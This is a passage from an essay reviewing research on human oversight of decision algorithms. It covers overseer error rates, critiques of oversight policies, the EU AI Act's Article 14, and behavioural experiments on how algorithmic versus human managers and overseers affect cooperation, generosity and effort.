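This ambiguity leads to a serious objection to visible oversight, which is that it may make people feel safer without making them any safer. Some arithmetic shows how easily that can happen. Suppose an algorithm gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. An overseer examines a share *r* of the cases, chosen at random. She corrects a share *c* of the mistakes she sees, but she also wrongly reverses a share *w* of the correct decisions. The new error rate is

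*e* − *r* × [*c* × *e* − *w* × (1 − *e*)]

Suppose the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, and the overseer corrects half of the mistakes she reviews but wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. If she reviews every case, the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%. If she reviews one case in five, it falls only to 9.4%, a change too small for an applicant to notice.

If the same overseer supervises an algorithm that is wrong only 2% of the time and examines every case, the error rate rises to almost 3%. She is as careful as before, but the algorithm now makes 49 correct decisions for every mistake, so she has far more chances to do harm than good. The better an algorithm's record, the more selective an overseer has to be to improve on it. She can do better by concentrating on doubtful cases, if she can identify them. The students in Zurich couldn't, at least where it mattered most, since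 they left the largest errors alone more often than the small ones.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies assume people can do this effectively, when they mostly can't. In the research he reviews, people both defer to algorithms and override them when they shouldn't, and they are poor at judging how accurate a prediction is.

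Working conditions make this worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Nicholson Price, a law professor involved in the patient research, similarly warns that clinicians may not be as available as patients would like.

Green's second criticism is that the policies protect the organisations that adopt them. An agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human who checks it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that human. Green calls the result a "false sense of security". If people are more forgiving of an AI's mistakes when a physician seems involved, as the Cambridge finding suggests, a hospital gains from making physicians visible, even if they have no time to check the AI's work.

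He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The proposal would then need public review and democratic approval. This is closer to what Knowles thinks the public wants, an authority that examines systems and can act against them, than to a clerk who approves decisions one at a time.

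The Max Planck ratings suggest that people are less gullible than the objection sometimes implies, since participants gave a largely passive official little credit. But they knew she was passive only because the researchers told them how often she did her own analysis. An applicant who reads that "a member of our team reviews every decision" can't tell whether the review takes an hour or four seconds. The risk of false reassurance therefore lies mainly in how organisations describe their oversight, and competing organisations have an incentive to describe it generously.

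### A trial in child protection

Overseers sometimes succeed. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score and kept full authority over the decision.

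Children whose teams had access to the algorithm later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant. Workers who had the algorithm's score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often than workers who didn't, though only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

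These results measure the effect of giving an algorithm's score to human decision-makers, whereas Green's critique is about using people to oversee an algorithm. To compare the teams with the algorithm alone, Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if the score had decided which families to investigate, because a trial without human decision-makers was neither legal nor practical. They estimated that the teams would have done better than the algorithm at preventing harm and limiting disparities. The workers avoided some of the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that would have resulted from using the scores alone. These estimates are evidence against the view that overseers only add errors, but they are weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

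The social workers had several advantages over the students in Zurich. The algorithm relied mostly on a family's past contact with child protection services and didn't use the new allegation, which the workers heard read aloud. The workers knew what the score left out, discussed each case until they agreed, and had been warned in training against deciding by the score alone. The students saw only a short profile and had no expertise in forecasting test results. Green's pessimism is probably most justified where an overseer has no information beyond what the algorithm already uses.

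Oversight in the trial was also effective, but almost nobody affected could see it. When the teams of social workers decided not to investigate a family, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them, let alone that the team had considered an algorithm's score and set it aside. The oversight therefore can't have changed how these families felt about the system.

### What Article 14 requires

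Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

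Article 14 requires effective oversight, meaning that the overseer can understand and stop the system, but it doesn't itself require anyone to tell the people subject to the system's decisions that there is an overseer.

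## Whether human oversight changes how people behave

To find out whether human oversight makes people more helpful or generous, researchers have to give them a chance to help a colleague, work for an employer or share money with a stranger, and observe what they do. Studies don't measure this when they show that people rate a supervised algorithm as fairer, or, as Sele and Chugunova found with students, that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its recommendations.

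An organisation that already uses an algorithm wants to know whether people will behave better once a human supervises it, so the useful test compares an algorithm on its own with a supervised one. Several experiments instead compare a person working alone with a person who uses an algorithm. These show how much worse people behave when the human in charge uses an algorithm, but not how much worse still they would behave if no human were involved.

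### Helping colleagues

In *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation*, Granulo and Caprioli (2024) found across five studies with 3,153 participants that people were less motivated to help others at work when algorithms carried out management tasks than when humans did. Motivation was also lower when an algorithm and a human manager did the task together.

In TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), the research team describes several of the studies. In a survey of transport, distribution and logistics workers, those with algorithmic managers were less inclined to support their colleagues. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for factors including job satisfaction, income and organisation size. It was smaller among workers who regularly socialised with each other, though a survey can't show that socialising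 was the reason.

A field experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned managers at random and measured what workers did. About 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a German van-rental company. An algorithm guided and evaluated half of them, and a person did so for the rest. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to write advice to help other workers with their slogans. Those managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice, and it was of lower quality.

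The slogans were about as good in both groups, so a company that checked only its workers' output would have missed the change. The people who lost out were coworkers who might have used the advice. Abel and colleagues, by contrast, found that less committed volunteers cut back on the evaluated task itself.

Neither group of slogan writers had a human supervising an algorithm, but the researchers tested that arrangement in another study. Each participant read about a human manager who either evaluated performance or planned work and schedules, and who did so alone or with an algorithm. The algorithm reduced participants' motivation to help only when the manager used it for evaluation. A further study of human involvement also found this effect when managers evaluated people with an algorithm's help.

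TUM School of Management still recommends involving human managers in evaluation, but acknowledges that this may not remove the problem. The scheduling result suggests that limiting what the algorithm does could also help. However, participants in that study were imagining a workplace, and what people say about an imagined colleague may differ from how they treat a real one.

Granulo and Caprioli's explanation is that algorithmic management leads people to objectify others. In *Human “Resources”?*, Belmi and Schroeder define objectification as treating people like objects, and propose that it is more common at work because people calculate costs and benefits more there. An algorithm that evaluates workers reduces each of them to a set of measurements. Someone who gets used to seeing colleagues this way may think of them mainly as sources of output and feel less obliged to help those who struggle.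 Scheduling doesn't involve judging anyone's worth, which may be why it had no such effect.

Another possible explanation is self-interest. Workers may help each other partly because a manager might notice and give them credit, whereas an algorithm that counts finished slogans would not reward helping. This would also make evaluation matter more than scheduling. But if this explanation were right, a human manager who can take helpfulness into account should remove most of the effect, and the effect persisted with human managers. That somewhat favours objectification, unless participants assumed that the manager would just follow the algorithm.

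### Lower pay and unchanged motivation

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) directly compared human, AI and mixed management in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They built a workplace in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. The 382 workers, all existing Minecraft players, had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. The pickaxe helped nobody, and workers earned more money for a better rating, so the experiment measures how people respond to a manager, not how generous they are.

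Before starting, workers described themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced players. After each round, a manager rated them on the same scale, and that rating determined their pay. The human managers were other participants who had performed very well in training. One AI manager applied rules based on how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe, and the other was trained on online workers' ratings of gameplay videos. In the mixed condition, a human gave the rating after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation.

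| Who gave the rating | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

If managers had accepted the workers' descriptions of themselves, average pay would have been about 28 cents. The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did. Yet its workers rated their evaluations as equally fair on average and reported no significant loss of motivation.

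Workers with human managers felt fairly treated when their rating matched or exceeded their own view of their ability, and unfairly treated when it fell short. Under the rule-based AI, this comparison affected workers' sense of fairness much less, whether the rating was low or high. In the mixed condition, Dong and colleagues found no significant sign of this weaker reaction, even though the AI had influenced the ratings. Workers in that condition found their evaluations slightly less fair than workers with only human managers did, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Their motivation didn't detectably change.

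The mixed condition also restored 8 of the 11 cents that workers lost under the rule-based AI. The human managers often gave higher ratings than the AI would have, so the gain came from their decisions rather than from the visibility of their oversight.

Dong and colleagues suggest that workers' motivation was unchanged under the AI because people tend to see algorithms as objective and without intentions, so a low rating from one may not feel like disrespect. If so, the unchanged motivation doesn't show that workers approved of the AI or thought 18 cents was the right amount.

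The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers inferred the muted emotion from fairness ratings rather than measuring it. Workers may instead have thought the AI was more accurate than a human manager and taken a low rating as information about their own ability. The AI and the human managers also rated workers differently. The rule-based AI put almost everyone in the middle category, so the workers it disappointed were typically advanced players who got 20 cents instead of 50. Human managers more often rated people as beginners, who got nothing, and that might feel unfair whether a person or an AI decides it.

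Workers also accepted machine managers only up to a point. Both perceived fairness and motivation fell under the harsher AI, which paid about 60% less than human managers. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* reports that people resisted algorithmic monitoring more than human monitoring. In one of its experiments, 157 people came up with ideas on a video call while either an algorithm or a human monitored them. Being watched may provoke people when a modest rating doesn't, particularly if they think the algorithm restricts what they can do.

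The workers in Dong and colleagues' study couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way to organise a protest. They worked for the AI for less than an hour, and they reported their own motivation. But if the researchers' interpretation is right, putting a human in charge makes workers more likely to resent bad treatment as well as to appreciate good treatment. Employers who want goodwill don't want resentment, but it is one of the things that discourage them from cutting pay.

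### When an overseer withholds a prediction

In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), 754 people in the United States and Britain played a dictator game in which they could share 200 points, worth £2, with a stranger.

The researchers had trained an AI tool on about 15,700 earlier decisions in such games. It used facts such as age, income and number of siblings to predict whether a person would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Everyone read that the tool was about 85% better than random guessing. That meant it was right 62% of the time, compared with 33% for a guess.

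Some participants then saw their prediction before deciding how much to give. For others, a "human expert" had decided beforehand whether they would see it. The experts were three people from an earlier survey who used AI at least weekly and had tried out the tool. Two approved it and one did not.

| What participants learned | Saw a prediction | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| They would not receive a prediction | No | 35.8% |
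| They would receive a prediction | Yes | 31.5% |
| An expert found the tool helpful and chose to show them the prediction | Yes | 31.7% |
| An expert did not find the tool helpful and chose not to show it | No | 29.1% |

Giving was lowest when the expert had withheld the prediction. These participants knew no more about their predicted behaviour than those who were simply told there would be no prediction, but they gave 6.7 percentage points less, a significant difference. They gave only 2.6 points less than participants whose prediction the expert had approved, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.375). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that hearing about the expert's refusal reduced giving, but not that a refusal reduces giving more than an approval does.

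The prediction can't have caused the drop among people who never saw it, so the cause must be something in the message. Participants learn from the message that the expert thought the tool was unhelpful, which isn't an obvious reason to be less generous to a stranger. They also learn that someone considered letting them have something and decided against it. Gorny and colleagues interpret the result as reciprocity, in which people reward kindness and punish unkindness.

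If this was punishment, it fell on the recipient, who got less money despite having no say in the matter. The expert had finished long before and lost nothing. Participants may have been irritated and a little less generous to whoever came next, or they may have felt entitled to keep more after being refused something. Gorny and colleagues also discuss reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems under threat. When they saw a prediction, participants who scored high on a reactance questionnaire were more likely to give less than the tool had predicted.

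An expert's approval may also make a forecast such as "You will give between 51 and 100 points" seem like a recommendation, because the expert has decided that people ought to see it. Participants were asked how far they saw the prediction as advice, and agreement averaged 2.8 when an expert had approved it and 2.4 when it came straight from the AI.

The experts' role differs from most of what organisations call human oversight. They decided once whether people could see the tool's output, and never looked at any individual's prediction. A supervisor who reviewed individual cases would send a more personal message, and her refusal might offend people more or less, depending on why they thought she had refused.

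### Guessing why someone overrode the score

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested whether people respond with gratitude when a human overrides an algorithm in their favour. Their 566 participants played borrowers in a trust game where the investor either kept 10 units of money or lent all 10, which then tripled to 30. The investors were real people from an earlier session, so the borrower's honesty had consequences for an actual person.

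Borrowers first answered questions about themselves. Depending on the group, either an algorithm or a rule based on human experts' judgements then predicted whether they would repay more than 10 units, enough for the investor to profit. Borrowers stated what they would repay under each prediction before learning which one they had received. They knew whether the investor had seen the prediction. Without a prediction, they repaid 12.15 units on average.

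| Prediction about the borrower | Did the investor see it? | Repaid when an algorithm predicted | Repaid when human experts predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay more than 10 | Yes | 13.45 | 13.77 |
| Will repay more than 10 | No | 13.22 | 13.58 |
| Will repay 10 or less | No | 10.45 | 10.74 |
| Will repay 10 or less | Yes, and invested anyway | 9.13 | 12.03 |

The last row covers investors who lent money despite seeing a warning about the borrower. Borrowers repaid about as much as they did without any prediction when the warning came from human experts, but a quarter less when it came from an algorithm. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant. When the warning came from an algorithm, the average investor lost money by lending.

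Borrowers repaid less after a bad prediction even if the investor hadn't seen it, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts, so the investor's decision doesn't explain all of the drop. Bauer and Gill think the prediction served as an anchor, a reference point that shifted borrowers' idea of how much they ought to repay. Borrowers repaid about 1.3 units less when the investor overrode the algorithm, and about 1.3 units more when the investor overrode the experts, than when the investor hadn't seen the prediction.

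Bauer and Gill attribute the lower repayments to "moral wiggle room", an ambiguity that people can use to justify acting selfishly. An investor who ignores a bad score might be showing trust, but a borrower could also decide that the investor doesn't much care about being repaid. Indeed, borrowers thought that an investor who had overridden the algorithm expected only 5.8 units back, compared with 12.6 when there was no prediction.

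This can't be the whole explanation, because borrowers thought that investors who had overridden human experts expected almost as little (6.4 units), yet they repaid those investors well. Borrowers seem to have thought it kinder to override the experts than the algorithm, because it meant ignoring advice that the investor trusted more. On average, they believed that investors considered the experts about 73% accurate and the algorithm about 64% accurate.

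Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 30% of investors are kind and lend whatever the score, while the rest care only about money and lend after a bad score only if they don't believe it. If 10% of these self-interested investors would disbelieve the experts, then among all investors who override the experts, the share who are kind is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 81%

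If half of the self-interested investors would disbelieve the algorithm, the share falls to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 46%

A borrower could then reasonably feel grateful in one case and doubtful in the other, although the investor did exactly the same thing.

But the borrowers were wrong about the investors. Investors expected the experts and the algorithm to be about equally accurate, at 66% and 67%, and so did the borrowers. Bauer and Gill call the borrowers' mistake second-order algorithm aversion, a belief that other people distrust algorithms. It suggests one way a good track record could affect cooperation through oversight. If people knew that a supervisor had good reason to trust an accurate algorithm, they might give her more credit for overruling it in their favour. Borrowers did repay more after an override if they thought the investor considered the prediction accurate, but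 this is a correlation, and the researchers did not vary the algorithm's record.

Borrowers whose survey answers suggested that they usually return favours changed their behaviour most. Their repayments fell from 13.7 units to 9.5 when an investor overrode the algorithm's bad prediction. Other borrowers hardly changed their behaviour after a bad prediction, perhaps because they already intended to keep the money and didn't need an excuse.

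Investors overrode bad predictions only about 15% of the time, so an organisation might rarely see this problem. But it would arise in the cases that people cite as the benefit of having a human in charge. For example, a manager who hires an applicant despite a low score, and tells him so, may think she has earned his loyalty, while he may conclude that nobody expects much of him.

### When other people may be using AI

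AI can reduce cooperation even when humans make every decision. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people at the University of Bonn play a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to consult AI. Half knew that the rest of their group was also banned from using it, while the others learned that some group members might use it to help them decide.

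Average contributions were 22% lower when other players might use AI (7.39 tokens) than when nobody could (9.53 tokens), even though all of the money went to human players and a human made each final choice. The paper's figure is 29% because it is calculated relative to the lower number. The evidence is modest, since the p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test.

Participants forecast that others would contribute an average of 7.3 tokens when they might use AI and 7.8 when nobody could, which is not a significant difference. But their impression of the group's standards clearly changed. They thought others would consider 6.6 tokens an appropriate contribution, compared with 8.6 in groups without AI. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI, rating their closeness at 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 for members who couldn't.

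Then the groups played a weakest-link game, in which everyone's return depends on the member who puts in the least effort. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help, because a player who reasons well can see that everyone gains if all make a full effort. Instead, effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours out of a possible 20. Uncertainty may have contributed, since one careless or badly advised member can waste everyone else's effort.

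Players had good reason to be unsure about what an AI would recommend. When the researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast gave that advice in 43 cases and recommended contributing everything in 54. Players could not know which chatbot the others might ask or whether the others would follow its advice.

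Another possible cause is that the rules were unequal. Participants who contributed less had learned that some group members could use a tool they couldn't, and may have resented this or felt less like part of a team. In the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, people who couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was deciding for their partner cooperated as much as usual, but they could also let ChatGPT decide for them. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which players without AI help saw assisted players as less warm and more competitive, yet overall cooperation didn't significantly change.

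The drop in contributions in the Bonn experiment suggests that people may care about how a human reaches a decision as well as whether a human makes it. That would weaken a common argument for oversight, that giving decisions back to humans will restore cooperation, though nobody in the experiment supervised an algorithm. For example, a caseworker who signs every letter herself may still seem more distant if recipients suspect that software told her what to write.

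### What a person in the final seat restores

Gorny and colleagues' dictator game provides the cleanest test of visible oversight in these experiments. Some participants received a prediction directly from the AI, and others received the same kind of prediction after an expert had approved the tool. The groups differed only in that the second knew about the expert. Predictions from the AI alone reduced giving by 4.4 percentage points, and approved predictions reduced it by 4.1. The expert's approval therefore restored almost none of the lost giving, although the published figures imply a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. A larger experiment could still find that approval restores much of the loss or reduces giving further.

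When a human made the final decision, Minecraft workers regained their usual sensitivity to unfair ratings and most of their lost pay, but neither change is an increase in cooperation. Workers again reacted to a rating as though it expressed someone's opinion of them, which can make them more willing to work for a generous manager and less willing to work for a mean one.

Human involvement seems least able to restore goodwill toward people other than the overseer and the person being judged. Employees in Granulo and Caprioli's research were less inclined to help colleagues even when a human manager used an algorithm to evaluate them, and a stranger lost money when the expert withheld a prediction. By contrast, Bauer and Gill's borrowers treated an investor well when they could see the investor's decision as a real favour to them.

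If the food bank's coordinator accepted an appeal that the scoring system had rejected, the volunteer might write the next one with more care because someone had believed in her, or she might decide that the food bank will accept anything. A sentence explaining what the coordinator liked about the appeal could determine which way she reacts, but none of these researchers tested whether giving people the overseer's reasons changes how they behave.

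## The visible person as beneficiary, witness or controller

When the food bank announces that a coordinator oversees its scoring system, volunteers learn that someone may catch the system's mistakes. They also learn that there is a person who may care how much money the appeals raise, may read what they have written, and may decide whether to use it. Any of these could make a volunteer try harder, even if the coordinator never corrects a score.

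A visible supervisor can change people's behaviour even if she does not make the algorithm more accurate. She can do this as a beneficiary who gains from what they do, a witness who sees it, or a controller who has power over what they must do or what they earn.

### A person who receives the money

An experimenter can test the beneficiary role alone by telling participants that a person will receive a machine's winnings, while making sure that this person can't watch the participants, decide anything or affect the machine. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, reports an experiment along these lines with 1,198 Americans, of whom 899 made decisions about money and the rest only received it.

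Each decision-maker played one of two games. In the dictator game, she chose 30 times between two ways of splitting money with a partner, one of which was better for her. In the reciprocity game, the partner moved first and either chose a third split or left the choice to her. Leaving the choice to her was kind if the partner gave up a better deal by doing so, and unkind if it deprived her of one. Some decision-makers had a human partner. The rest had a machine that imitated human first moves, and the researchers varied what they said about its earnings.

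| Partner | Who received the partner's money | How often participants shared |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant, who played no part | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants had no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

These figures combine the two games. In the dictator game alone, people were almost twice as willing to share when another participant received the machine's money as when they had no information, according to *Sample Project*, a summary of the research by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

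Participants shared 15 percentage points less with a machine than with a human partner when they were not told who would receive the machine's money. Naming another participant as the recipient restored about 10 of those points. Unlike the earlier comparison between the ChatGPT and AI-agent experiments, this one isolates the effect of a real recipient, because the researchers changed only what they said about the money. Sharing was still 5 or 6 points lower than with a human partner, even though a person received the money in both cases, so using a machine as an intermediary seems to reduce sharing somewhat.

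To study motives more closely, the researchers estimated how much weight, *w*, participants gave to their partner's money:

satisfaction = (1 − *w*) × own money + *w* × partner's money

Someone with this attitude will give up *w*/(1 − *w*) pounds to make her partner one pound richer. When participants were ahead of a human partner, *w* was 0.35, so they would give up a little over 50p. When they were ahead of a machine whose money went to a person, *w* was about 0.25, so they would give up just over 30p. For the other machines, it was close to zero. When participants were behind, *w* was close to zero for every partner.

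In the reciprocity game, participants gave a human partner's money 0.13 more weight after a kind move and 0.10 more after an unkind one. The results were similar for machines with a human recipient, but for the other machines both figures were zero or slightly below. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that reciprocity disappears when no human benefits. But reciprocity was weak even toward humans, whose money got only 0.03 more weight after a kind move than after an unkind one, so most of what disappeared looks like general goodwill toward the partner.

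The study's statistical model classed 55% of participants as "spiteful" when their partner was a machine whose money went to nobody, compared with 11% when the partner was human. The label is misleading because keeping that money deprives nobody.

This matters for the machine penalty because most researchers haven't told participants what happens to the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 earlier studies, and 132 of them didn't mention it. Fourteen said that the machine earned the money, seven said that it went to a person who had played no part, five said that nobody would receive it, and two paid the programmer. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from what participants assumed about the money.

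Players seem to have made convenient assumptions about who received the machine's money. Among those who had no information, 42% said after playing that nobody received it, and 4% thought the experimenter kept it. Of 150 other people who read the same instructions but didn't play, only 18% thought nobody received the money, and 21% thought the experimenter did. The researchers argue that players believed what made selfishness easier to justify. Alternatively, making 30 decisions without any mention of a recipient may have persuaded players that there wasn't one.

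A human beneficiary doesn't always change behaviour. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, participants still exploited an AI agent when it earned money for an institution, which may be too remote to arouse much sympathy. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019) found in *Trust in humans and robots* that people invested similar amounts in humans and in robots programmed to return money as humans had. Their social emotions differed, though, and depended partly on whether the outcome affected another person. But investors hope to get money back, so investing is a weaker test of concern for a beneficiary than sharing is.

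An experiment on oversight should tell participants how the supervisor is paid. If they suspect that her bonus depends on their work, they may work harder to help her rather than because she checks the algorithm. Paying her a flat fee, and telling participants so, would remove that motive.

### A person who is watching

Liefooghe and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more with an algorithm when another person is present. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 101 people in three groups played online against the same algorithm. One group joined a video call with the experimenter and believed they were playing against her. Another group also met her on a call, but learned that they would play against an algorithm she had programmed while she stayed online. The third group played against the algorithm without a call.

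The players took turns as trustor and trustee in two blocks of 64 rounds. If the trustee honoured the trustor's trust, both won 20 points. If the trustee abused it, the trustee won 40 and the trustor won nothing. The algorithm honoured trust 75% of the time in one block and 25% in the other.

| Supposed opponent | Chance of trusting the opponent | Chance of honouring the opponent's trust |
|---|---|---|
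| The experimenter | 43% | 34% |
| An algorithm, with the experimenter online | 30% | 23% |
| An algorithm, with nobody online | 23% | 20% |

The only significant difference in these averages is between 43% and 23%, so the experimenter's presence did not clearly raise cooperation with the algorithm. It may have slowed a decline, since cooperation fell as the game went on and fell fastest when people played the algorithm with nobody online. For honouring trust, this fall was significantly faster than in the group with the experimenter online (p = 0.045). For granting trust, the difference narrowly missed significance in the main analysis (p = 0.06) but was significant in the additional analyses.

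The opponent's behaviour affected trust more than the experimenter's presence did. Across the three groups, participants trusted the opponent 42% of the time when it usually honoured that trust and 22% when it usually didn't. The gap between human and algorithmic opponents did not depend on this record.

Liefooghe and colleagues suggest two ways in which a person's presence could increase cooperation. Participants may have attributed some of the person's intentions to the algorithm, or they may have become more self-conscious about behaving well because she was there as a witness.

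The design can't separate the two, because the experimenter had also programmed the algorithm, so people may have cooperated with it out of politeness to her. The group without a call hadn't met anybody, so a friendly welcome alone might have kept the others cooperating. Participants had also enlarged the game until it covered the video call, so they couldn't see whether she was looking. The points were worth nothing, so participants lost nothing by being generous. A cleaner test would put the same stranger in every call, pay her a flat fee, give her no connection with the algorithm, and tell only half of the participants that she could see their choices.

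Research that did not involve algorithms gives some idea of how much a witness might matter. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers. The average correlation between being observed and behaving prosocially was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was 0.35 when the observers only observed, 0.20 when only the experimenter was watching, and 0.10 when participants merely felt watched.

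The highest figure rests on only 12 effects, and in one of those experiments the observers stood directly behind the participants. A supervisor who occasionally opens a file is much less intrusive. Bradley and colleagues also found a stronger effect when other people could respond to the participant's actions (0.25) than when they couldn't (0.12), so a witness with some power may influence people more than one who only watches.

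Some researchers have replaced the human witness with an image of eyes, which can't earn money, make decisions or remember anyone. In an early public goods experiment, half of the players saw pictures on their screens of Kismet, an MIT robot that looks obviously mechanical apart from its humanlike eyes. These players contributed 29% more than the others. The experimenters took this as a sign that people react to eyes involuntarily, even when they know nobody is there.

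Later evidence on generosity has been much less encouraging. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, found no evidence in two meta-analyses that such images make people more likely to give or make them give more. The first meta-analysis covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) failed to reproduce the effect in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, and *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* found no evidence of it among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A more recent meta-analysis of 91 articles found a small positive effect, but it covered many kinds of behaviour besides generosity.

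In the best-known field experiment on watching eyes, people paid more into an honesty box for coffee when there were pictures of eyes on the wall than when there were pictures of flowers. Daniel Nettle, who helped run the experiment, thinks critics have confused field settings like this one with the laboratory. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) argues that laboratory participants already know an experimenter is watching and are often generous to begin with, so a picture can't add much. He expects pictures of eyes to work where people don't know they are in an experiment, few people are around to watch and most people don't bother to help.

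This point about the meta-analyses is fair, but it doesn't show that pictures of eyes change behaviour. *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behaviour among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018) found no effect in the field either. It also raises the possibility that participants in laboratories simply took the eyes as a hint about what the experimenter wanted to see. Bradley and colleagues found that being observed mattered more in laboratories than elsewhere, although they included real observers as well as pictures.

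Images of eyes may discourage bad behaviour more than they encourage good behaviour. *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. A photograph of the coordinator on the food bank's website might therefore deter a volunteer from copying someone else's appeal, but there is little reason to expect it to make her write a better one.

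### A person who decides

People may respond to a controller because she can cost them money or because they take her decision personally. An algorithm can cost them the same amount, so comparing how people respond to each helps show whether it matters in itself that a human decides.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, made this comparison with 244 workers, nearly all students in Vienna. Each worker was paired with a principal, who acted as the employer. In five rounds of 90 seconds, the worker dragged up to 50 sliders to their midpoints, and each correct slider earned both of them 12 points.

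Before each round, either the principal or an algorithm acting for her decided whether the worker had to reach a minimum number of sliders. A worker who fell short earned nothing, while the principal was still paid for every slider. The researchers set the minimum at 4, 13 or 26 sliders depending on the group, so the principal or algorithm chose only whether to impose it. The algorithm decided at random, but workers didn't know this.

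A human principal profited from the work in both cases, so only the decision-maker changed. Over the five rounds, workers placed more sliders when the principal imposed the minimum than when she didn't. When the algorithm decided, the minimum made no difference. How strict the minimum was didn't matter either.

The evidence for a difference between human and algorithmic control is suggestive at best. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), and the planned analysis of the first round found no effect of control. The human principals also chose when to impose the minimum, while the algorithm imposed it at random, which makes the human principals' workers harder to compare.

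Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a human or the algorithm had set it (p = 0.94), so the results don't show that human control motivates people and algorithmic control doesn't. The gap was among workers who faced no minimum. They placed somewhat fewer sliders when a human had chosen not to set one than when the algorithm hadn't set one (p = 0.055). Workers may have relaxed when a person let them off. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had expected the opposite, that workers would see a principal's restraint as a sign of trust and work harder in return.

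Workers were also paid for each slider, so higher output isn't evidence of generosity. The trust game that followed is a better test. Each worker had 100 points and could send any number of them to the same principal. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, although the average amount sent did not change significantly.

The paper's abstract links this loss of trust to human principals, but the main analysis found no difference between workers controlled by a human and those controlled by the algorithm. Workers may therefore have held a principal responsible for a decision she had no part in. An exploratory analysis suggests that human control reduced men's trust more than algorithmic control did, but only 79 of the workers were men.

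Workers under a human principal produced more with a minimum than without one, even though they reported lower motivation (3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0). Under the algorithm, they rated their motivation at 3.8 in both cases. They also considered the decision to impose a minimum less benevolent when a human made it than when the algorithm did.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe an experiment by Strobel with a result that also favours human control. Workers chose more effort when a human manager, rather than an automated process, set the threshold for a bonus, but they only stated an effort level and did no work. To test the controller role alone, an experimenter could let a person who earns nothing from the work and never sees the results decide whether to impose a minimum. An algorithm would then copy her decisions for another group of workers.

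### Telling the roles apart

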